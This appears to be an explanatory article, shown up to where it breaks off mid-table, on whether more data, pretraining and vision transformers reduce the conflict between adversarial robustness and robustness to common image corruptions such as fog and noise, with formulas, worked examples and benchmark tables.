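# Do large data, pretraining and vision transformers remove the conflict between adversarial and corruption robustness?

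## Adversarial training, common corruptions and the conflict between them

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine" to a picture. Researchers train it on labelled photographs and then test it on photographs that were not in the training set. Its clean accuracy is the share of these test photographs it labels correctly. Most robustness research uses either CIFAR-10, which contains 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, or ImageNet, which contains full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes.

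The networks come in two main designs. Nearly all the early robustness studies used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each unit in an early layer responds to a small neighbourhood, and later layers combine these responses to cover more of the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them by self-attention, which lets every patch use information from every other patch from the first layer onwards, with weights that depend on what the patches contain.

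A network that classifies clean images accurately can still fail when those images are altered. Someone who knows the network's internals can make it return the wrong label by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Unintentional corruptions such as fog, sensor noise, camera shake or heavy compression also cause errors. Adversarial training is the usual defence against adversarial examples, but in early experiments it reduced some of the errors from common corruptions and increased others, sometimes by a lot. Researchers have since tried it with far more data, pretraining (training on a large dataset before the target task), larger networks and vision transformers. How much these remove the conflict between adversarial and corruption robustness is an open question.

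### The objective and the attack inside it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem nested in another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L_{\mathrm{worst}}(\theta, x, y)\big], \qquad \text{where}\quad L_{\mathrm{worst}}(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

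Here x is an image, written as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. The pair comes from the data distribution D, and E means an average over such pairs. θ is the network's weights. The loss L grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The perturbation δ is a list of changes, one per pixel value, and S is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. $L_{\mathrm{worst}}$ is therefore the highest loss that the attacker can cause on that image, and adversarial training adjusts the weights to make its average as low as possible. Replacing $L_{\mathrm{worst}}$ with L gives standard training.

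S usually contains every δ whose size in a stated norm is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the budget on a few pixels or spread it over all of them.

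Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which works as follows:

1. Start at the clean image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For each value, this gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss.
3. Move every value a small step α in its direction. Under the ℓ∞ norm only the sign of the gradient matters, so all values move by the same amount.
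4. Project: return any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted value, and keep all values within the valid range for an image.
5. Repeat the gradient, the step and the projection a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

For example, a pixel might have a clean value of 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 105, 107 and then 109, and the projection brings it back to 108.

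The training loop then feeds the attacked images to the network in place of the clean ones and updates the weights as usual. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed. This takes much more compute than standard training, since a ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes to the single one that each update normally needs. The fast gradient sign method is a faster variant that takes one step of size ε. It works well at small perturbation budgets, but at larger ones a network can learn to resist the one-step attack and remain vulnerable to PGD.

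Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their PGD attack, which they believed was the best result yet. They also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, which gave an early reason to expect that model size would matter.

Robust accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack with a stated budget. Any such figure is an upper bound, since a better attack might find errors that the chosen one missed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, therefore scored submissions with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break. Its budgets have become reference points: 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet in the ℓ∞ norm, and 0.5 on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm.

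### How researchers measure ordinary damage

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the common test of corruption robustness. It applies 15 simulated corruptions to the ImageNet validation images: three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, so there are 75 corrupted versions of each of the 50,000 validation images, or 3.75 million images in total. CIFAR-10-C applies the same scheme to CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers to use both datasets only for testing, not for training.

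Corruption accuracy is a network's average accuracy on images corrupted in ways chosen independently of that network. Robust accuracy is its accuracy under the worst perturbations an attacker can find for it. These definitions don't imply that the two rise together.

Papers on ImageNet-C often report mean corruption error, or mCE, instead of plain accuracy. Some kinds of damage are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a fixed yardstick. If $E^{f}_{s,c}$ is the error rate of network f on corruption c at severity s, then

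$$\mathrm{mCE}_f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a network mislabels 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50% of the foggy images at the five severities, and AlexNet mislabels 50, 60, 65, 70 and 75%. The sums are 200 and 320, so the network's corruption error for fog is 200/320, or 62.5%. The mCE is the plain average of the corruption errors for all 15 corruptions. For ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the published values range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur, and their average is just under 77%. This means that ResNet-50's error is about 77% of AlexNet's, averaged over the corruptions, not that it mislabels 77% of damaged images. A lower mCE is better, but some papers report 1−mCE, for which higher is better.

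Two practical points affect comparisons between papers. CIFAR-10 has no standard AlexNet baseline, so studies on CIFAR-10-C report average accuracy. The public ImageNet-C files have extra JPEG compression, which can greatly change measured accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested one network on the most severe Gaussian noise and got 57% accuracy when they added the noise themselves, but 10% on the downloadable files.

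### Early results with opposite signs

Adversarial training would not obviously help with corruptions, because corrupted images lie far outside the region it protects. On CIFAR-10-C, the most severe fog moves an image by an average ℓ2 distance of about 10, and even JPEG compression moves it by about 2, whereas adversarial training usually uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

Ford and colleagues gave a geometric argument that adversarial training should improve robustness to random noise. If a classifier's boundary is roughly flat near an image, and it misclassifies a fraction μ of copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then the nearest error lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a CIFAR-10 image, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error 0.23 away, while a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away. Under the flatness assumption, training that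 moves the boundary away from the image must also reduce errors on noisy copies, but the argument does not cover corruptions such as fog.

Their measurements on CIFAR-10-C fit this well. They compared a standard network with an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, released by Mądry's group. The adversarially trained network was more accurate on shot noise (82.8% against 59.3%) and glass blur (80.2% against 51.1%), but less accurate on fog (72.7% against 90.4%) and contrast (77.0% against 92.2%). At the highest contrast severity, its accuracy was 55.3%, against 85.7% for the standard network. Averaged over their corruptions, which excluded Gaussian noise, the adversarially trained network was more accurate, at 80.9% against 76.3%. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) linked the losses to how fog and contrast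 mostly alter the low spatial frequencies of an image, its broad gradations of light and dark.

On ImageNet, however, a 2020 comparison by Rusak and colleagues found that publicly available adversarially trained networks did no better on ImageNet-C than standard ones. Many came to believe that adversarial training does not improve robustness to corruptions, or even reduces it. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) objected that such comparisons used existing robust networks, whose makers had chosen the perturbation budget to resist attacks and had not tuned it for corruptions.

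They tuned the budget by training a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, with a range of values on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and kept the value that gave the best corruption accuracy. Standard training reached 74.6% on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training in the ℓ∞ norm reached 82.7% with a budget of 1/255 but only 73.8% with the usual 8/255, and the best ℓ2 budget, 0.1, gave 83.4%. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 95.1% to 93.6% for the ℓ2 network. A larger network, WideResNet-28-10, improved by a similar amount, from 75.6% to 85.5%.

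Choosing a budget by its score on the test corruptions slightly favors the method. Kireev and colleagues therefore repeated the selection using four other corruptions, and on CIFAR-10 they got the same budget.

Their breakdown by budget is more informative than the averages. These are accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10-C for ℓ2 adversarial training, where a budget of 0 means standard training:

| Corruption | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
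|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Accuracy on fog and contrast falls with every increase in the budget, starting with the smallest. At the leaderboard budget of 0.5, average accuracy is still almost five points above standard training, but accuracy has dropped by 27 points on fog and 26 on contrast. Even at the tuned budget, accuracy on these two corruptions is below standard training, although gains on other corruptions outweigh the losses.

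The result is weaker on larger images. On the ImageNet subset, the standard network scored 47.5%, the best ℓ∞ network 47.7% and the best ℓ2 network 48.4%. The ℓ∞ gain of 0.2 points is too small to rely on, and the ℓ2 gain of 0.9 points is modest.

The two studies disagree even on whether the average effect is positive or negative at the budget that matters most for security. Both tested ℓ∞ networks trained at 8/255 on CIFAR-10-C. Ford and colleagues found a gain of 4.6 points, while Kireev and colleagues found a loss of just under one. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to a smaller network and other training settings. The two averages also cover slightly different corruptions.

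The comparison also depends on data augmentation. Kireev and colleagues trained their standard network with only random flips and crops, and tuned adversarial training scored nine points higher on CIFAR-10-C. When they added AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each training image, the same standard network reached 86.6% without any adversarial examples, three points above the tuned adversarial training. Combining AugMix with ℓ2 adversarial training raised accuracy by about two more points, to 88.3%. A fair comparison therefore has to hold both augmentation and architecture fixed. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a larger survey of ImageNet networks, still found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within a given architecture.

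### Three claims about scale

Papers that report progress from larger datasets or networks often conflate three claims that need different evidence. Here, the corruption gap is a standard network's accuracy on corrupted images minus that of an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. A positive gap means that adversarial training lowers accuracy on corrupted images.

The claim that corruption accuracy rises with scale concerns only adversarially trained networks. One could test it by training a series of them with the same budget and recipe, enlarging only the data or the network, and checking whether corruption accuracy rises. A positive result would be useful but unsurprising, since larger networks and datasets tend to raise accuracy of every kind. It would not show that scale removes the conflict, because standard networks may improve even more. Suppose that a small standard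 network scores 50% on corrupted images and its adversarially trained counterpart 40%, and that at a larger scale they score 70% and 58%. The adversarially trained network has improved by 18 points, but the gap has widened from 10 points to 12.

To show that the corruption gap shrinks with scale, a study must compare each robust network with a standard network that has the same architecture, training data and augmentation, and find that the gap narrows as both are scaled up. The perturbation budget must stay fixed and robust accuracy must not fall, because Kireev and colleagues' results show that defending against weaker attacks is enough to close the average gap on CIFAR-10. The study must also report fog and contrast separately, since gains on noise can hide them in the average. Comparing error rates is useful too, because the accuracy gap can shrink while the robust network's relative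 error rate grows. For example, if the standard network's accuracy rose from 50% to 90% and the robust network's from 40% to 84%, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 6, but the robust network would go from making 1.2 times as many errors as the standard one to making 1.6 times as many.

**One model reaches the best of both.** This is by far the most demanding of the claims. Showing it would require a single set of weights that matches both the strongest adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack at the usual budget and the strongest standard networks on ImageNet-C. A gap can shrink without reaching zero, and a robust network that matches its own standard counterpart may still trail a standard network with a better architecture or more data. Kireev and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 networks do not qualify, despite their corruption scores, because their ℓ∞ network was trained against changes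 one eighth the size of those in the usual test, and their ℓ2 network against changes one fifth the size.

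## Why more data might or might not remove the conflict

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images as well as on fog and low contrast, and nearly all the theory concerns the drop on clean images. Two explanations of that drop lead to different predictions about more data. The finite-sample explanation is that a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, but the training set is too small for training to find it. If so, the drop should shrink toward zero as the data grow. The feature explanation is that a standard network gets some of its accuracy from weak patterns that an attacker can reverse. If so, adversarial training has to discard these patterns however much data there is, and the drop should level off above zero.

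### Robust training needs more examples

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple model that Schmidt and colleagues proposed in 2018. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input x is a list of d numbers, equal to yμ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each number. The entries of μ are about 1 in size and σ is much larger, so each number alone is only weakly related to the label. The learner averages y·x over n training examples to get a list of weights, then classifies a new input by the sign of its weighted sum.

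Let n₀ be the number of examples that gives useful clean accuracy, and d the number of dimensions in the data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that resisting ℓ∞ changes of size ε takes about n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) examples, up to a logarithmic factor, with any learning method. If n₀ stays fixed, quadrupling d doubles the number of examples needed.

A rough calculation for the averaging learner shows where the formula comes from. Each learned weight equals its true value, about 1 in size, plus an estimation error of about σ/√n, which shrinks with more data. On a clean input these errors push the score in random directions and mostly cancel. An attacker can make them all push the same way, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. While estimation errors dominate, that sum is about dσ/√n, and the true signal contributes about d to the score. The attacker therefore succeeds until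 n reaches roughly ε²σ², which in this model equals n₀·ε²√(d/n₀).

Labelled images are expensive, but Carmon and colleagues reasoned that robustness mostly requires predictions to stay stable around each input, which does not in itself take labels. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train a standard network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to assign labels, called pseudo-labels, to a large set of unlabelled images.
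3. Adversarially train a new network on both sets together.

The first network does not need to be robust, because it only labels clean images. In the Gaussian model, Carmon and colleagues proved that n₀ labelled examples are enough for high robust accuracy if the learner also has unlabelled inputs in proportion to n₀·ε²√(d/n₀). In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) independently proved a similar result.

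On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones. Compared with the same type of training without the extra images, accuracy under their strongest attack at 8/255 rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Returns diminished, with 100,000 extra images giving about half the gain of 500,000, but the researchers warned that tuning problems blurred this trend. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, 531,000 unlabelled images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and supplying their true labels added only 0.4 points more.

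### How correct extra examples can lower clean accuracy

A shortage of data explains low robust accuracy more easily than it explains lower clean accuracy, because the altered images used in adversarial training have correct labels, and it is less obvious why they would do harm. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that extra correct data can do harm even in linear regression without noise, where the true function is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

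Their learner has more weights than the data can determine, as large networks do. Among all the settings that fit the training data exactly, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose two inputs have true weights of 1 and 0, and neither input varies in the training data. The learner sets both weights to 0. If the training data gains one correctly labelled example in which both inputs equal 1, the output is 1, so the weights must sum to 1. The smallest solution is 0.5 each. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was exactly right, is off by 0.5.

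Test error weights each squared mistake by the variance of its input. If the two inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and variances λ₁ and λ₂, the extra example changes the error from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4, which is larger whenever λ₂ exceeds 3λ₁. A second extra example that changes the inputs in a different proportion would determine both weights and reduce the error to zero. The harm comes from having too few examples together with a preference for small weights that does not match the data.

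For noiseless linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training removes the trade-off. The resulting model's clean error is no higher than the standard learner's, and its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data and perturbations that never change the correct answer.

On CIFAR-10, they found that the clean-accuracy gap between standard and adversarial training narrowed as the labelled training set grew. An earlier paper from the same group, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), found the same trend in a small curve-fitting problem. The 2020 paper also tested robust self-training with the 500,000 unlabelled images. All four networks below have the same architecture, and the robust accuracies are for a 20-step gradient attack at 8/255:

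| Training on CIFAR-10 | Extra unlabelled images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8 | 58.5 |

When standard and robust training both use the extra images, the clean gap is 4.6 points, down from 7.9 without them. Eleven times as many images therefore removed a little over 40% of the gap, which is progress but leaves open whether more images would remove the rest. Comparing robust self-training with the original standard network gives a smaller gap of 3.4 points, but that comparison leaves out the improvement that standard training also gets from the extra images.

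### Features that an attacker can reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in which more data cannot help. One strong feature equals the label y with probability p and its opposite otherwise. The other d features are weak, each with a small mean η in the direction of the label and noise of standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of many predicts the label very accurately. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η changes each weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, so the average predicts the wrong label.

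They proved that in this model any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. The bound follows from the distribution of the data, so it holds for every learning method and every sample size.

The following example extends their model to corruptions, which they did not study. The strong feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and each weak feature has mean 2/√d times the label and unit noise. With d = 10,000, the weak means are 0.02 in size, while the strong feature is +1 or −1.

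A classifier can average the weak features. The average has mean 2/√d and standard deviation 1/√d, so its mean is two standard deviations on the correct side of zero and clean accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%. An ℓ∞ attack of size 4/√d (0.04 here) can shift the mean to two standard deviations on the wrong side, which cuts accuracy to 2.3%. The attack is far too small to flip the strong feature, so adversarial training against it produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature and has 90% accuracy with or without the attack.

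The next two corruptions are not aimed at either classifier. The first lowers the strong feature's agreement with the label to 70%. The second adds independent noise of standard deviation 3 to each weak feature, which raises the total standard deviation from 1 to √10 and lowers the first classifier's accuracy to Φ(2/√10), about 74%.

| Test condition | Averages the weak features (%) | Uses the strong feature (%) |
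|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.7 | 90 |
| Attack with budget 4/√d | 2.3 | 90 |
| Strong feature agrees only 70% of the time | 97.7 | 70 |
| Noise on the weak features | 74 | 90 |

Robust training helps against one corruption and hurts against the other, much as it helps with noise and hurts with fog on CIFAR-10-C. Infinite data would change none of these numbers, because the distribution already determines both classifiers and nothing is left to estimate. The best standard classifier would also give the strong feature some weight and reach 98.8% accuracy on clean inputs, but its accuracy would still fall to about 7% under attack. The comparison with fog is only an analogy, since it assumes that fog damages the features robust networks depend on.

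The result depends heavily on the perturbation budget. With a budget of only 1/√d, a quarter of the one above, the weak features still indicate the correct label after the attack. The best robust classifier of this kind then combines them with the strong feature and keeps 98.1% clean accuracy. When the strong feature's agreement falls to 70%, the classifier's accuracy drops only to 94.4%, rather than to 70%. This fits the earlier finding by Kireev and colleagues that small budgets reduce accuracy on fog and contrast far less than the usual budgets do.

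### Objections and conflicting measurements

Raghunathan and colleagues objected that attackers in vision tasks are allowed only changes too small for people to notice. People still recognise the altered images, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist, and a theoretical model in which none exists describes vision poorly. Tsipras and colleagues had already partly answered this by noting that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. They added that even if an ideal classifier exists, current networks may still get their accuracy from such features and lose it under robust training. Human vision shows that a good solution exists, but adversarial training on more photographs might not find it.

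Another possible explanation, which Nakkiran put forward in 2019, is that networks are too small to represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust, even though one exists. If so, larger networks should help where more data would not. Raghunathan and colleagues doubted this because deep networks are already large enough to memorise randomly labelled training sets. But their argument does not settle the matter, because memorising a training set is a weaker requirement than being correct throughout a neighbourhood of every test image.

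Early results also differ. Tsipras and colleagues varied the amount of training data on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet. With few examples, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, most clearly on the digits, but with more data it gave lower clean accuracy than standard training. Raghunathan and colleagues, however, found that this gap shrank on CIFAR-10 as the data grew.

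Theoretical work by Min and colleagues in 2020 suggests one way to reconcile the two sets of experiments. In their model, the gap first widens with more data and then closes if the attacker is weak. If the attacker is strong enough to change the correct answer, the gap persists even with infinite data. The experiments may therefore have measured different parts of the same curve, but Min and colleagues tested their theory only in simulations.

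### Two results on transformers from 2026

The feature account does not depend on convolutional networks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies transformers whose attention step omits the usual softmax, which makes the mathematics tractable. Each transformer trains on many two-class tasks and must then solve a new one from clean labelled examples in its input, without any change to its weights. The attacker alters only the input to be classified.

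Within a task, each direction i of the input has a mean μᵢ, which is its signal about the label, and a variance λᵢ, which is its noise. The classifier that is most accurate on clean inputs gives that direction the weight μᵢ/λᵢ, so it relies heavily on directions with little noise, even if their signal is small. The most robust classifier uses μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ grows with the size of the perturbation the attacker is allowed. The added τ matters most where λᵢ is small, so robust training makes the classifier rely less on weak signals with little noise.

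An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose one direction has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. The clean classifier weights them 1 to 20 and is 98.7% accurate on clean inputs. With τ = 1, which corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of 0.54, the robust classifier weights them about 5 to 2 and is 86.0% accurate on clean inputs. Under attack, the clean classifier is 0.5% accurate and the robust one is 69% accurate.

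Kumano proved that the loss of clean accuracy persists even with infinitely many training tasks and infinitely many examples per task, if the attack budget is nonzero and the directions carrying signal have at least two different variances. If those directions all have the same variance, both formulas give the same classifier up to scale, and no clean accuracy is lost. The finite-sample effect also appears in this setting. Under somewhat different assumptions, robust prediction on a new task needs a number of examples proportional to √d, while clean prediction needs one. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and part of a measured gap could shrink with more data while the rest remains.

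Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers with softmax attention on two-class tasks made from real images. On Tiny ImageNet tasks, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256 tasks, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%. Clean accuracy there fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop smaller than the variation between runs. These experiments are small and cannot show what happens in the limit of infinite data.

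Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favourable result in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, using a simplified two-layer vision transformer and inputs in which one patch carries the class signal and the others contain only noise. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation budget is moderate, adversarial training brings both clean and robust test error close to zero. But the noise patches carry no information about the label, so robust training has no weak but useful features to discard. The result differs from Kumano's largely because the two analyses assume different data, and neither shows that attention itself creates or removes the conflict.

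### From clean images to corrupted ones

These theorems compare clean accuracy with robust accuracy, and they apply only partly to corruptions. A network that loses accuracy on clean images will probably lose some on very lightly corrupted ones, which are nearly the same images. Under stronger corruptions, the gap in clean accuracy does not determine which classifier is more accurate. In the two-feature illustration, the standard classifier leads by 7.7 points on clean inputs, leads by 27.7 when the strong feature becomes less reliable, and trails by 16 under noise.

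The regression example has the same limitation. If both inputs have variance 1 on clean data, the extra example lowers the error from 1 to 0.5, so robust training appears beneficial. If a corruption raises the second variance to 10 and the weights stay the same, the error is 1 without the extra example and 2.75 with it. A guarantee about clean error, such as the one for robust self-training, therefore does not extend to foggy images.

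With enough data to determine every weight, this corruption gap would also vanish, because both learners would find the true function. The training images would have to vary in all the ways the corruption does, and a larger collection of clear photographs might not. Raghunathan and colleagues' definition of a harmless perturbation includes brightness and contrast changes, but adversarial training usually covers only small changes to pixel values. Carmon and colleagues left open whether unlabelled data would also improve robustness to changes that no attacker has chosen.

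### Which account fits real images

Theory cannot settle whether more data removes the conflict, because each theorem assumes a data distribution and nobody can write down the distribution of photographs. Nor can anyone measure how much of a network's accuracy depends on features that an attacker could reverse with a perturbation of 4/255. The answer may also differ between perturbation budgets and between corruptions, so more data could close the gap on one corruption but not on fog.

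Researchers can narrow the possibilities by measuring the gap at a fixed budget as the training set grows. A decline alone is weak evidence for the finite-sample account, since a gap that falls from 8 points to 5 could eventually reach zero or level off at 4. Images from the web or from generative models let researchers test larger training sets, and a gap that stops shrinking while the data keep growing would favour the feature account.

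## The same ImageNet architecture trained with and without adversarial examples

The best direct evidence on the corruption gap comes from pairs of networks with the same architecture, one trained on adversarial examples and one trained without them. Liu and colleagues published many such pairs in 2023 in ARES-Bench, a benchmark of 55 ImageNet networks. They concluded that, for any given architecture, there is a trade-off between adversarial robustness and natural robustness, meaning accuracy on altered or unusual images that no attacker has chosen. Their ImageNet-C scores support this for every pair except one, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which standard network is the baseline.

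### What the benchmark contains

The convolutional networks range from older designs such as ResNet to ConvNeXt, a 2022 design with features taken from transformers, including larger filters and an input divided into patches. The transformers include the original ViT, Swin (which processes the image at several scales) and XCiT (which uses a different form of attention). Most designs come in several sizes, labelled S, B (or M) and L.

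Liu and colleagues compared four kinds of training. Standard networks trained only on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images. Pretrained networks first learned from ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images in about 21,000 classes. Self-supervised networks first learned from images without labels. The robust networks trained on adversarial images made by a three-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The researchers trained robust versions of ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin themselves, took the robust XCiT networks from RobustBench, and downloaded most of the standard networks. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 random validation images.

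Each network also took ten tests with no attacker:

- Three use photographs similar to the training data: the ImageNet validation set, a newly collected replacement called ImageNet-V2, and ImageNet-Real, which has revised labels.
- Four use images that differ from the training data in content or style. ObjectNet has unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, ImageNet-A has photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, ImageNet-R has art and cartoons, and ImageNet-V shows objects from viewpoints chosen to be difficult.
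- The last three are ImageNet-C, Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the texture of each image, and ImageNet-Sketch, which has black-and-white sketches.

### Scores on ImageNet-C

Liu and colleagues reported ImageNet-C results as 1−mCE (higher is better), and one point on this scale is slightly less than one point of accuracy. Each gap below is the standard or pretrained model's score minus the robust model's score.

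| Network | Standard | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Adversarially trained | Gap to standard | Gap to pretrained | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 | – | 15.3 | 8.0 | – | 34.1 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50.5 | 56.3 | 36.5 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 54.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 53.2 | 59.6 | 38.8 | 14.4 | 20.8 | 56.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 55.4 | 63.7 | 40.7 | 14.7 | 23.0 | 60.1 |
| Swin-S | 45.1 | 50.6 | 37.1 | 8.0 | 13.5 | 55.6 |
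| Swin-B | 45.6 | 56.4 | 39.3 | 6.3 | 17.1 | 57.3 |
| Swin-L | – | 61.3 | 43.4 | – | 17.9 | 62.3 |
| ViT-S | 32.0 | 47.1 | 27.8 | 4.2 | 19.3 | 43.7 |
| ViT-B | 34.3 | 57.5 | 36.6 | −2.3 | 20.9 | 49.7 |
| XCiT-S | 50.1 | – | 28.5 | 21.6 | – | 43.1 |
| XCiT-M | 50.5 | – | 30.2 | 20.3 | – | 47.0 |
| XCiT-L | 50.2 | – | 32.0 | 18.2 | – | 49.6 |

Larger and more modern robust networks do better on corruptions. Corruption scores rise with size within every family, and across families they rise from 15.3 for ResNet-50 to 43.4 for Swin-L. Robust accuracy rises too, so the improvement does not come from weaker defences.

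Design and training settings seem to matter more than size here. A robust ResNet-152 with 57 million parameters scores 24.4, while a robust Swin-S with 47 million scores 37.1. Swin-L is four times as large as Swin-S but scores only 6.3 points higher. Some of that gain may come from extra data. Liu and colleagues credit ImageNet-21K weights with making larger robust networks practical to train, but they do not say in their results which robust networks started from those weights.

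The mCE gap between robust and standard networks shows no consistent trend with size. For ConvNeXt, it goes from 14.0 to 14.4 to 14.7 points as size increases. This is best read as flat, since there is only one network of each kind at each size. Robust ConvNeXts have 1.28, 1.31 and 1.33 times the mCE of their standard counterparts. The gap narrows with size for Swin, ViT and XCiT. For ResNets, it is 8.0 points at 50 layers, 9.0 at 101 and 6.3 at 152.

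Where the gap narrows as the networks grow, it does so mostly because the standard networks have stopped improving. The three standard XCiTs score 50.1, 50.5 and 50.2, and standard Swin gains only half a point from S to B, while the robust versions gain about two points at each step. More data would probably let the larger standard networks improve again. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, Swin rises from 50.6 to 56.4 to 61.3. Against these pretrained baselines, the gap widens with size in all three families that have them, from 19.8 to 23.0 for ConvNeXt, from 13.5 to 17.9 for Swin and from 19.3 to 20.9 for ViT.

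The pretrained comparison overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the pretrained networks were trained on about ten times as many images. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a Swin-B from pretrained weights, but reported only its clean and robust accuracy.

The pretrained scores still matter for the claim that one model can match the best networks on both adversarial and corruption robustness. In this 2023 benchmark, the network most robust to adversarial examples, Swin-L, scores 43.4 on ImageNet-C, 22 points below the top score of 65.3, from a pretrained ViT-L with standard training.

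The robust Swin-L scores higher than the standard ResNet-152 (30.7) and even the standard ViT-L (35.4), so comparing a new robust network with an old standard one could make the conflict seem to have disappeared.

### Results on the other natural tests

Adversarial training does not lower every natural score. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for ImageNet-C, where it gives 1−mCE.

| Test set | ConvNeXt-B, standard | ConvNeXt-B, robust | ViT-B, standard | ViT-B, robust |
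|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 83.8 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 73.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 73.7 | 64.9 | 61.6 | 60.4 |
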